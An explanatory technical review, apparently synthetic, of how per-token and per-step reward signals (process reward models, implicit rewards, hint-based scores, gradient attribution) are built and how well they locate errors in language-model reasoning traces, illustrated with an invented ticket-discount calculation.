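# Per-token reward signals as a way to locate where a language model's reasoning goes wrong

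## What is a per-token reward, and what counts as the place where reasoning went wrong?

A per-token reward is a number that rates how helpful or harmful one token was in a language model's output. A token is the unit of text that the model produces at each step of generation, such as a short word, part of a long one, a number or a symbol. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call that text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A reasoning step is a sentence or line of the trace and contains many tokens. Per-token rewards began as a training tool that let developers make helpful tokens more likely and harmful ones less likely. A sharp drop in the reward may also show where the reasoning went wrong.

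Reasoning traces are long enough to make a signal that locates the error useful. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives trace lengths of about 500 tokens for a school-level word problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for a hard competition problem. DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

### One score for a whole trace

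Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and an update makes high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less probable. The score is usually an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. For other tasks, developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts the score an attempt deserves.

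In the standard formal treatment, which Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, set out for language models, each token is an action. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, and the reward is zero until the last token. The simplest update rule, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, then comes to

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

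Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ the text of the attempt, $R$ the outcome reward and $b$ a baseline, such as the average reward over several attempts. The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives token $y_t$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, based on the problem and the preceding tokens. The bracket in front of the sum does not depend on $t$, so every token of the attempt has the same multiplier.

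Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so the average reward is 0.25. Every token in the two successful attempts gets +0.75, and every token in the six failed ones gets −0.25. As Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *InT*, training therefore discourages sound steps in failed traces and reinforces idle or mistaken ones in successful traces. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro look for the first mistake in failed traces, and more than 60% of those mistakes came after the fiftieth step. In those traces, at least fifty sound steps get the same penalty as the mistake. On hard problems there may be no signal at all, because every token gets zero when all eight attempts fail. In one set of Olympiad-level problems, over 80% of the groups of attempts contained no success when training began.

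The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of dividing credit for an outcome among the actions that led to it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares it to learning chess without a coach, where a player sees the result once per game and doesn't learn which move caused a loss. Similarly, a model that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem and gets a reward of zero may have done the operations in the wrong order or made a calculation error, but the reward is the same in both cases.

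### Success probability and advantage

One remedy is to score the steps. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, distinguish an outcome reward model, which gives one score after the last step, from a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step. A PRM needs a correctness label for every step, while an outcome model needs only one label per trace (*A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025).

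Another remedy needs no labels beyond the final answer. Stop the trace after token $t$, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it arrives at the correct answer. Each continuation is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that succeed estimates the success probability at that point, also called its value:

$$V_t = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, estimated it from 64 rollouts at each token position. The advantage of a token is the change in value that it brings, $A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$. It is positive for a token that makes success likelier and negative for one that makes it less likely. At the end of the trace nothing remains open, so $V_T$ equals the outcome reward $R$, and the advantages add up:

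$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = R - V_0.$$

*OPPO* (2026) treats the right-hand side as a total amount of credit to divide among the tokens in the trace. If the model solves a problem nine times in ten, the tokens in a failed attempt together account for a 0.9 drop in the chance of success. Most tokens account for almost none of that drop. When Kazemnejad and colleagues computed these changes step by step on competition problems, most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

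Per-token rewards are a training signal, but they also came to be used for diagnosis, because when the reward is flat across most of a text and falls in a few places, readers can check those places for errors. In an early example, *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) computed a reward for every token from a model trained only on people's preferences between whole summaries. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level post to a management one, and coloured each token by its reward. The planted errors stood out, and the rest of the text barely changed. They presented this as an illustration and called for a larger study. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, went further and required a learned reward to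 show where reasoning first fails. They locate the error at the largest fall in reward between one token and the next. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a model rereads an attempt knowing only whether it was right or wrong, and its token-level feedback is still concentrated in a small part of the text.

Treating the largest drop in reward as the error is appealing because nobody has to mark the mistakes in advance. But it assumes that a failure has one location, which can be doubtful even in a five-line calculation.

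### An invented example

A buyer purchases fifteen tickets at 12 each, gets a fifth off the total and pays with 200. The full price is 180, the discount is 36 and the amount due is 144, so the correct change is 56. A model working out the change writes the trace below. The trace and its success probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Step | Text | Success probability after the step | Change |
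|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 12 × 15 = 180 | 0.92 | |
| S2 | I'll do the discount in my head | 0.45 | −0.47 |
| S3 | a fifth of 180 is 30 | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| S4 | 180 − 30 = 150 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| S5 | the change is 50 | 0 | −0.12 |

The largest drop is at S2, but the first false statement is S3. A checker that tests only the answer detects no error before S5. The place where this trace went wrong could mean the first false or unjustified statement, the token after which success becomes unlikely, the text that changes a scorer's output, or the event in the model's computation that caused the failure.

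### Four meanings of "where it went wrong"

Most people would probably point to S3, the first false statement. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, look for the first step whose claims the problem and the earlier steps cannot justify. Being first matters because later steps can inherit an error. The arithmetic in S4 and the subtraction behind S5 are correct, and both steps are wrong only because they inherit the 30. For this reason, Jia and colleagues label the trace up to each point, so once it contains an error it stays erroneous however it continues. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) applies the same idea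 to tokens by having a judge model identify the wrong ones and ignore any whose error comes from earlier text. Under this definition, the location depends only on the problem and the text, so it would be the same whichever model wrote the trace.

Success probability depends on what the model is likely to do next, and that is why it can fall before anything false appears. Suppose that after S2 the model writes either 36 or 30, and that a trace with 36 goes on to succeed 95 times in 100. For the value after S2 to be 0.45, the model must write 36 in three continuations out of eight, since

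$$\tfrac{3}{8}\times 0.95 + \tfrac{5}{8}\times 0.15 = 0.45.$$

The value after S2 already includes the risk of the slip at S3. If the model had been certain to write 30, the value after S2 would already have been 0.15 and would not have dropped at the false statement. A drop therefore marks where failure became likely, which may not be where the mistake appears. The same mismatch occurs in a real trace shown by Ko and colleagues, where neither of two sharp drops falls on the number that the model miscalculated.

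The location also depends on which model continues the reasoning. With a model that never errs on a fifth of 180, the value would stay high through S2 and first fall at S3 or later. A model that rechecks its work might recover from S3 too, and then the value would change little before S5. Setlur and colleagues point out more generally that when a model is capable enough to succeed from any step, its advantages are near zero everywhere and do not separate good steps from bad.

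Researchers disagree about which of these two things a step score should measure. Setlur and colleagues want it to measure progress towards the answer, partly because a model that is still searching may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. Jia and colleagues object that a score based on later success makes the actual error hard to find. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, use the name PRM only for a model that judges whether the present step is correct, and call a predictor of future success a value model, because rollouts can reach right answers from wrong steps and wrong answers from right ones. Much of this disagreement comes from different purposes. Correcting the ticket trace requires changing S3, but a developer who wants fewer such traces might do better to discourage S2,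 the decision to skip the written working.

When a trained network does the scoring, the score may fall for reasons unrelated to correctness. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public step scorers on 4,687 traces, altered in ways that left the correctness labels unchanged. Some scorers were sensitive mainly to the position of steps and others to an inflated number of steps. Zhang and colleagues found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the step with the final answer, which suggests that they had shifted toward scoring outcomes. Such a scorer would flag S5, but one that penalizes improbable tokens probably would not. Thinking Machines used a large model to grade a smaller one's attempt at a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, penalizing each token to which the larger model gave a low probability. The heavy penalties fell on tokens that began misleading phrases. The wrong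 final answer drew no penalty because the preceding text had made it entirely predictable.

The place where reasoning went wrong can also mean an event in the network's computation. Thirty is a sixth of 180, so the network may have retrieved the wrong fraction, or it may have retrieved the right one and divided badly. The written line is the same in both cases. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) comes closer to this level by tracing how information passes through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, and identifying the tokens that drive the answer. But a token that carries a lot of information to the answer isn't necessarily where the fault arose. The "30" in the ticket trace would presumably carry a lot, but the fault lies in whatever produced it.

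### Two senses of faithfulness

A score is faithful to the outcome if it matches the causal effect of the token on the final result. A causal effect is always relative to an alternative, and Zhang's survey makes the alternative explicit. Take the token that the model wrote, $a$, and a replacement $a'$ drawn from some stated distribution $q$. Restore the same state before each, continue both in the same way, and compare the rewards:

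$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R \text{ with } a\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R \text{ with } a' \sim q\big].$$

If $q$ is the model's own distribution over next tokens, $\Delta$ is the advantage defined above. A drop measured with enough rollouts therefore accurately reflects the outcome, but only for that model and sampling method.

Recorded text without reruns can be a much weaker basis for judging how an action affects success. Zhang constructs two worlds with identical records, in which a hidden factor decides the action and every recorded attempt succeeds. The action raises the chance of success by a half in one world and lowers it by a half in the other. The worlds differ only in what would have happened under a different action, which no record contains. Zhang therefore treats the scores of PRMs and similar models as proxies until they are calibrated against real continuations or interventions.

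An attribution divides a reward model's score among the tokens in its input. It is faithful to the scorer if it shows which tokens affected the score. A measure can be faithful to the scorer but not to the outcome, or the reverse. Suppose a reward model gives the ticket trace a low score solely because of the "50" in S5. An attribution that highlights the "50" is faithful to the scorer, although S5 accounts for only 0.12 of the lost success. The rollout drop at S2 is faithful to the outcome, but it reveals nothing about the reward model, whose score in this example did not depend on S2.

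These two questions need different experiments. We can test whether the words "in my head" made the model less likely to succeed by removing them, having the model continue from there many times, and checking whether its success rate returns to about 0.92. To test whether the reward model was responding to those words, we can remove them from the finished trace, leave the rest unchanged, and score it again.

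## How is a reward assigned to a single token or step?

Developers can score parts of a trace by training a network on labelled steps, comparing the probabilities two models give the same token, comparing one model's probabilities with and without a hint, or dividing a step's score among its tokens. These scores estimate different quantities, even though they look alike when plotted along a trace. The same mistake can cause a large drop in one score and almost no change in another.

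### Process reward models

A PRM starts out as an ordinary language model. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two linear layers that output a single number, and read that number at the last token of each step. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the training loss counts only the outputs at step boundaries, such as line breaks. Training therefore sets no target for the tokens inside a step, so the network's outputs there have no defined meaning.

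Other PRMs keep the original layer and express the judgement as a token. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) learns to predict a special token after each step that contains no error, and the step's score is the probability of that token:

$$r_t = p_\theta(\text{no error} \mid x, \text{steps } 1,\dots,t).$$

The score of the whole solution is the product of the step scores, so one bad step pulls everything down.

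The training data usually records where the first wrong step is. Write $c_t$ for the probability that the PRM gives to step $t$ being correct. The objective in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) then raises the probability of the recorded position $j$,

$$p(j) = (1-c_j)\prod_{t<j} c_t ,$$

and for a solution without errors it raises the product of all the $c_t$. If a PRM gives the first three steps of the ticket trace 0.98, 0.95 and 0.10, the probability that S3 is the first error is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.84. Steps after the first error do not enter the formula, because it is unclear what "correct" would mean for a step that builds on a false one.

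The labels can come from people. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback on each step with feedback on final results at OpenAI. The step feedback came from human judgements, 800,000 of which were released as the PRM800K dataset. The best model solved 78% of a representative subset of the MATH competition problems. A score learned from such labels estimates the chance that a human annotator would accept the step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this is not necessarily a judgement on whether the model is on the right path.

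Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Math-Shepherd*, generated theirs automatically by running several rollouts from the end of each step. A soft label is the estimated probability of success, while a hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if all fail. Nobody has to read the steps, but the rollouts take a lot of computation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, count 80 continuations for a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step, and put the total computation at 38.8 times that of training an outcome reward model.

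Hard labels can mark a wrong step as correct, as the ticket trace shows. After the false statement in S3, each rollout has a 0.15 chance of success, so the chance that all eight fail is $0.85^8$, or about 0.27. The hard label therefore marks the false statement as correct nearly three times in four. Repeating this calculation for every step puts the first "wrong" label on S3 in 27% of cases, on S4 in 26% and on S5 in 46%. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would tend to flag the mistake late. Yuan and colleagues argue more generally that a hard label overestimates the value of a step because it reflects the best outcome the rollouts can reach, not the average one. Soft labels have the opposite weakness on hard problems, where sound steps get low scores because the model seldom finds the answer.

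Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on each kind of label and tested how well they found the first wrong step. They scored each PRM out of 100, combining its accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. A PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5. With 860,000 samples, PRMs scored 46.5 when trained on labels from a judge model (a language model that checks each step) and 40.1 when trained on rollout labels. This ranking fits the distinction they draw between a PRM and a value model. So does their remedy, which was to keep a sample only when the judge and the rollouts agreed on the position of the error. This kept about 40% of the samples, and a PRM trained on those did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Before this filtering, hard and soft labels gave similar results. After filtering, in a larger run that cut 3 million samples to 1.5 million, hard labels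 were clearly better.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step as a whole. To score every token, developers can train a classifier on demonstrations or take an outcome model's output at each position, but much recent work computes token scores from a pair of language models.

### The implicit reward

Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the two models give the same text. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, called the reference, and $s_t$ is the problem plus everything written before token $t$, then training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

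$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,y_t) - \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the solution to this problem contains a reward for each token.

Let $W(s)$ be the best total, reward minus penalty, that a model can expect from state $s$ onwards, with $W=0$ once the text has ended. Choosing token $a$ in state $s_t$ brings its own reward, the reference model's contribution to the penalty, and whatever is still obtainable afterwards:

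$$Q(s_t,a) = r(s_t,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t) + W(s_{t+1}).$$

What remains of the penalty is $-\beta\log\pi(a\mid s_t)$, which rewards the model for spreading its choices. A standard result gives the distribution that makes the best compromise between high $Q$ and spread:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s_t) = e^{(Q(s_t,a)-W(s_t))/\beta}, \qquad W(s_t) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s_t,a)/\beta}.$$

Take the logarithm of the left-hand equation, insert the expression for $Q$, and move the reference term across. The result is

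$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + W(s_{t+1}) - W(s_t).$$

The left-hand side is the implicit reward, which requires only the probabilities that two models assign to a token. If training has reached its optimum, this equals the right-hand side, which is the token's own reward plus the change the token made to the expected future reward.

In reasoning tasks the only reward comes at the end, so for every earlier token the implicit reward is simply a change in $W$. That resembles the advantage, but $W$ is not the success probability. If the outcome reward is 1 or 0 and the reference model succeeds from a given point with probability $p$, then

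$$W = \beta\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

This is close to $p$ when $\beta$ is very large and, if success is possible, close to 1 when $\beta$ is very small.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model wrote the line "a fifth of 180 is 30" in the ticket trace. When it reaches the number, it writes 30 with probability 5/8 and 36 with probability 3/8. Writing 30 lowers the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.15. With $\beta=0.5$, the formulas above give an ideal trained model that writes 30 with probability 0.316. The probabilities of the other four tokens are made up, with small differences between the two models like those real models would have.

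| Token | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fifth | 0.600 | 0.630 | +0.049 | +0.024 |
| of | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 0.900 | 0.880 | −0.022 | −0.011 |
| is | 0.800 | 0.840 | +0.049 | +0.024 |
| 30 | 0.625 | 0.316 | −0.682 | −0.341 |

The false number stands out, and its score is near the −0.30 change in success probability. The trained model still writes 30 almost a third of the time, so a token can be fairly likely despite a strongly negative implicit reward.

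The agreement depends on $\beta$, however. Adding up the implicit rewards of the tokens in each step gives the change in $W$ over the step, and for the whole ticket trace an ideal trained model would produce these changes:

| Step | Change in success probability | Implicit reward, β = 0.5 | Implicit reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2, discount in the head | **−0.47** | −0.29 | −0.04 |
| S3, a fifth of 180 is 30 | −0.30 | **−0.34** | −0.05 |
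| S4, 180 − 30 = 150 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| S5, the change is 50 | −0.12 | −0.28 | **−0.89** |

The largest fall is in a different place in each column, even though the trace and the chances of success are the same. When $\beta$ is small, $W$ barely changes until success becomes impossible, then falls all at once. Anyone who uses the largest fall to locate the error is therefore relying partly on $\beta$, a training setting unrelated to the error. It is less clear how much this matters for trained models, because they do not reach the ideal solution and their totals need not lie between 0 and 1.

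### Learning it from preferences, outcomes or demonstrations

The derivation assumes a model trained against a known reward. In practice developers often run it backwards. They define the reward of a whole answer as the sum of its log-ratios,

$$r_\theta(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

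and adjust $\pi_\theta$ until these totals fit the data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues analysed, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the preferred answer to have the higher total. The unknown starting value $W(s_1)$ is the same for both answers and cancels, so the data never needs to contain a number.

Yuan and colleagues showed that preference pairs are unnecessary too. It is enough to know whether each answer was right. If $l$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, they minimise

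$$-\,l\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y)\big) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y))\big).$$

This is how one would train any outcome reward model, and the step and token scores come out of it without further work. They support this with a proposition: the sum of the implicit rewards up to token $t$ equals

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\mid y_1,\dots,y_t\big],$$

an average of the final reward over the ways in which the reference model might continue, with extra weight on the good endings. The average lies between a soft rollout estimate and a hard one, and $\beta$ determines where.

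The proposition holds for any two language models, even a pair never trained on a correct answer, because its proof uses only the fact that the probabilities of all continuations under $\pi_\theta$ add up to one. It guarantees that the token scores are consistent with the total $r_\theta(y)$, but not that the total is related to correctness. That depends on training, which constrains the total only for the whole answers in the dataset. Whether the credit also falls on the right tokens depends on how well the model generalises, which no theorem guarantees.

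Yuan and colleagues' experiments support using the method to choose among answers, a somewhat different purpose from locating errors. They trained a scorer on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used it to pick the best of 64 candidate answers to each test problem, rating each candidate by its lowest-scoring step. The scorer beat their own reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd* with a small fraction of the compute, and adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels to the training brought no improvement. Picking the best answer requires wrong solutions to contain a low score somewhere, but not necessarily at the mistake. Scoring requires running both the trained model and the reference model, which takes about twice the usual compute. Leaving out the reference model lost little or no accuracy when the scorer was built on a model that had already gone through preference training.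 This shortcut looks riskier for locating errors, because without the reference model the score is just the token's log-probability, which falls at any unusual word.

Different token rewards can produce the same comparison between two answers to a prompt. If $\Phi(s)$ is an arbitrary number assigned to each state, adding $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward can change every token's reward. The additions cancel over a complete answer except for the two ends, so two answers to the same prompt compare exactly as before. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such rewards can't be distinguished using preference data. The log-ratio is the one that equals an advantage, which makes it a natural choice for credit assignment, but it won't reproduce the original token rewards, if there were any.

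*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) tracked token scores through DPO runs and found that the tokens with the largest scores early in training were often not the ones with the largest scores at the end. Scores also varied more between checkpoints where the reference model was less certain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86), so a large score at such a position may be mostly noise. Earlier researchers had complained that the implicit reward overweighted punctuation and line breaks, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that those scores came from models early in training. Zero is also not a neutral score. For tokens sampled from the reference model, the average implicit reward at any position is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence between the trained and reference models, so it is negative whenever their predictions differ. A mildly negative score is therefore no cause for suspicion unless it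 is well below the scores of neighbouring tokens.

Demonstrations alone can also produce a token reward. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict expert answers without comparisons or correctness labels. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert was pursuing. The log-probability of a token under the fine-tuned model then equals $r + W(s_{t+1}) - W(s_t)$, the same expression as before with $\beta=1$ and no reference model.

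Log-probabilities are never positive, so a sum of them favours short answers. To remove that bias, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through the same fine-tuning:

$$\hat r_t = \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_{\text{half}}(y_t\mid s_t).$$

This reward is the change in the token's log-probability over the second half of fine-tuning. Calculating it requires almost no computation beyond the fine-tuning itself, which used 100,000 demonstrations. One example is a wage problem in which overtime pays 1.2 times the normal rate. Changing 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution gave the "2" before the decimal point a low reward and barely changed the rewards for most other tokens. This example covers only one altered answer, much like Rafailov and colleagues' example of an altered summary. The method also assumes that the demonstrations are good, and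 it would presumably give a low reward to a correct step written in a style the experts never used.

### Scores from a scorer that has seen a hint

Training a second model is one way to get a second opinion on a token. A cheaper way is to give the scorer information that the writer did not have, such as a worked solution, the final answer or feedback on the attempt. With $h$ for this hint, the privileged-context score of a token is

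$$d_t = \log q(y_t\mid s_t,h) - \log\pi(y_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the model that wrote the trace and $q$ is the scorer. In on-policy self-distillation $q$ is the same model, or an earlier copy of it, with the hint in its prompt. The method is on-policy because the scorer rates text that the model itself has written, and training then moves the model towards the scorer's probabilities. If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.625 on its own and 0.05 when it also sees that the right change is 56, then $d=\log(0.05/0.625)\approx-2.5$. The calculation takes one pass with the hint and one without, and no rollouts.

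The meaning of $d$ depends on the hint. Suppose that the scorer used the hint exactly as probability theory prescribes. Bayes' rule would then give

$$d_t = \log\frac{P(h\mid s_t,y_t)}{P(h\mid s_t)},$$

so the score would measure how much the token raised the probability of the hint being true. If the hint were "this attempt ends in the right answer", the score of the "30" would be $\log(0.15/0.45)\approx-1.1$, the logarithm of the relative change in success probability. If the hint were "this attempt ends in a wrong answer", the score would be $\log(0.85/0.55)\approx+0.4$, and the mistake would get a positive number. Real models follow Bayes' rule only loosely, and many hints are closer to instructions than to facts. Before reading a low $d$ as a sign of error, one has to know what the scorer took the hint to be asking for.

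*Self-Distillation Zero* uses an instructive hint. The scorer, called the reviser, receives the problem, the complete attempt and one sentence. If the attempt was wrong, the sentence is "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." If it was right, the sentence is a proposal to rephrase the solution. The reviser then assigns each token of the attempt the probability it would give that token if it were writing the new version.

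An ordinary model is bad at revising its attempts. Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved by only 1.1 percentage points on a set of competition problems when it did so. Fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of successful revisions raised the improvement to 5.0 points. Without this fine-tuning, distilling the reviser's feedback into the model barely helped. So the hint is useful only if the scorer can act on it. The hint's content matters too. A related method that normally shows the scorer a full solution did much worse when it showed only the final answer.

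To see how the feedback was distributed, they took 200 attempts, sorted the tokens in each by the KL divergence between the writer's and the reviser's predictions at that token, and divided them into 20 equal groups. In wrong attempts, a small fraction of the tokens accounted for most of the divergence, while in right attempts it was spread much more evenly. The comparison with right attempts is informative because a few tokens would rank highest in any text.

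Concentration is not the same as accuracy, however, since feedback can be concentrated in the wrong place. For accuracy, *Self-Distillation Zero* offers one annotated example, a wrong solution in which the reviser turned against the tokens of a faulty symmetry argument and favoured those of a correct approach with coordinates. (The published scores have the opposite sign to $d$, so the faulty tokens appear there as large positive values.)

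All of this applies to models that write short, direct solutions. Models that reason at length try ideas and abandon them, and a reviser told that the attempt failed cannot easily distinguish a harmless false start from the error that caused the failure. Applying the related method, with full solutions, to Qwen3-4B in its long-reasoning mode worsened its results on competition mathematics.

### Splitting a step's score among its tokens

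If a good PRM already exists, it may be enough to ask which tokens its score depends on. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define the influence of a token as the change in the PRM's score when a blank takes its place. A network represents each token as a vector, its embedding. If $E$ is the list of embeddings for the text so far, $e_i$ the embedding of token $i$ and $e_\varnothing$ that of the blank, the influence is

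$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}).$$

A negative influence means that the score would rise without the token. Measured directly, this takes one run of the PRM for every token. Wu and colleagues estimate it from the gradient, which records how fast the score changes as each embedding changes:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^\top(e_i-e_\varnothing).$$

One forward and one backward pass yield the estimate for all tokens at once. The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the token and the blank. Such approximations are reliable for small changes, so they may be inaccurate when a whole word is replaced.

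The best blank was a padding token that almost never occurs inside an answer. Training with it gave an average of 53.8% on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 50.3% with the end-of-response token. Their explanation is that an end-of-response token carries information about whether the answer is complete, so it changes the judgement, which a blank should not affect.

They do not use the influences as rewards directly. The reward of token $i$ in a step with score $R_s$ is

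$$R_i = R_s + \eta\,w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{\lvert I_i\rvert}{\sum_j\lvert I_j\rvert},$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of that step and $\eta$ is normally 0.5. Every token thus gets the full step reward, plus a supplement in proportion to its influence. Wu and colleagues keep the step reward as a baseline because the gradient estimates are noisy. If the token rewards consisted of the estimates alone, a few bad ones could dominate an update, whereas with the baseline an error can only change the size of the supplement.

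The formula also doesn't use the sign of the influence. Suppose the PRM gives S3 a score of −0.8, and the influences are +0.02 for "fifth", +0.08 for "180", −0.30 for "30" and zero for the rest. The weights are then 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75, and the rewards are −0.82 for "fifth", −0.88 for "180" and −1.10 for "30". "30" rightly gets the heaviest penalty. But "180", which was correct and raised the PRM's score, gets a heavier penalty than "of", which had no influence. A version that uses the sign would give "180" a reward of −0.72 and leave "30" at −1.10.

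The signed version seems clearly better for finding errors, but it did worse in training, averaging 52.6% against 53.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that positive and negative influences within a step are usually out of balance, and they leave a better use of the sign to future work. However, the conference version of the paper gives the same two figures for a comparison between the plain gradient estimate and a more elaborate one called integrated gradients, so it is hard to know what the 1.2-point difference measures. That version also uses different weights, proportional to $e^{I_i}$. In a step with a negative score, those weights put the heaviest penalty on the token that helped the score most.

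The method works well as a training signal. On the same benchmarks, the same model scored 48.0% when trained with rewards for only the final answer, 50.6% when the PRM's step scores were added, and 53.8% when those scores were divided among the tokens. In a separate comparison on mathematics and programming, the method reached 40.7%, against 36.0% for PRIME, which learns an implicit reward from outcomes during training. The quality of the PRM matters about as much as the method, since using the weakest of three PRMs lowered the score from 53.8% to 50.0%.

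None of these figures shows that the heaviest penalties fall on mistakes. The method carries over the PRM's errors, and it attributes each step's score only to tokens in that step. If the PRM gives S4 a low score because of the wrong discount in S3, the penalty goes to the tokens of S4.

### The constructions side by side

In the table, a pass is one run of a model over the trace.

| Score | Formula | Data | Cost | What the number means |
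|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with human labels | $P(\text{step } t \text{ correct})$ | Human judgements of steps | Expensive labelling, then one pass | Chance that an annotator would accept the step |
| PRM with rollout labels | $P(\text{step } t \text{ correct})$ for hard labels, expected success rate for soft ones | Problems with known answers | About 80 rollouts for a ten-step solution, then one pass | Hard labels: chance that at least one rollout succeeds. Soft labels: success probability |
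| Implicit reward from preferences or outcomes | $\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$ | Preference pairs, or right and wrong answers | One training run, then two passes | Change in $W$, if training reached its optimum |
| Implicit reward from demonstrations | $\log\dfrac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$ | Expert answers | One fine-tuning run with a saved checkpoint, then two passes | How far later fine-tuning favoured the token |
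| Privileged-context score | $\log\dfrac{q(y_t\mid s_t,h)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}$ | A solution, answer or feedback for each trace | Two passes, sometimes after training the scorer | How far the hint changes the token's probability |
| Gradient-based split | $R_s(1+\eta w_i)$ | A trained PRM | One forward and one backward pass | The step's score, enlarged for tokens that the PRM responded to |

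## How accurately do these rewards find mistakes in mathematics?

Mathematics is the easiest subject in which to test whether a fall in the score marks a mistake, because a step is usually right or wrong and experts can tell which. Researchers either plant an error in a correct solution, so that they know its exact position, or collect errors that models made themselves and have people find the first one. The scores locate simple planted errors well but do much worse on natural ones, partly because of how the planted tests work.

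### The largest fall as a detector

Fanconi and colleagues tested their rule that the largest one-token fall in reward marks the error. Their method, R-AIRL (reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), learns a reward from experts' worked solutions. Its critic is a language model whose output layer they replaced with one that produces a single number per token. The critic learns to tell good traces from bad ones, while a second model learns to write traces that the critic rates highly.

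The good traces are the expert traces and any traces from the second model that end in the expert's answer. The bad traces are the second model's traces that end in a different answer, and expert traces that the researchers deliberately corrupted. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a program corrupts the expert traces by flipping the sign of an operation, shifting a number by a small random amount, or swapping the final answer with an earlier number.

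If every expert trace counted as good and every model trace as bad, the critic could succeed just by recognising the experts' style. In a trial with a small model, a critic without the answer comparison ranked a correct trace above an incorrect one 62% of the time. Using the answer comparison to sort the model's traces raised this to 77%, and adding all three kinds of corruption raised it to 85%.

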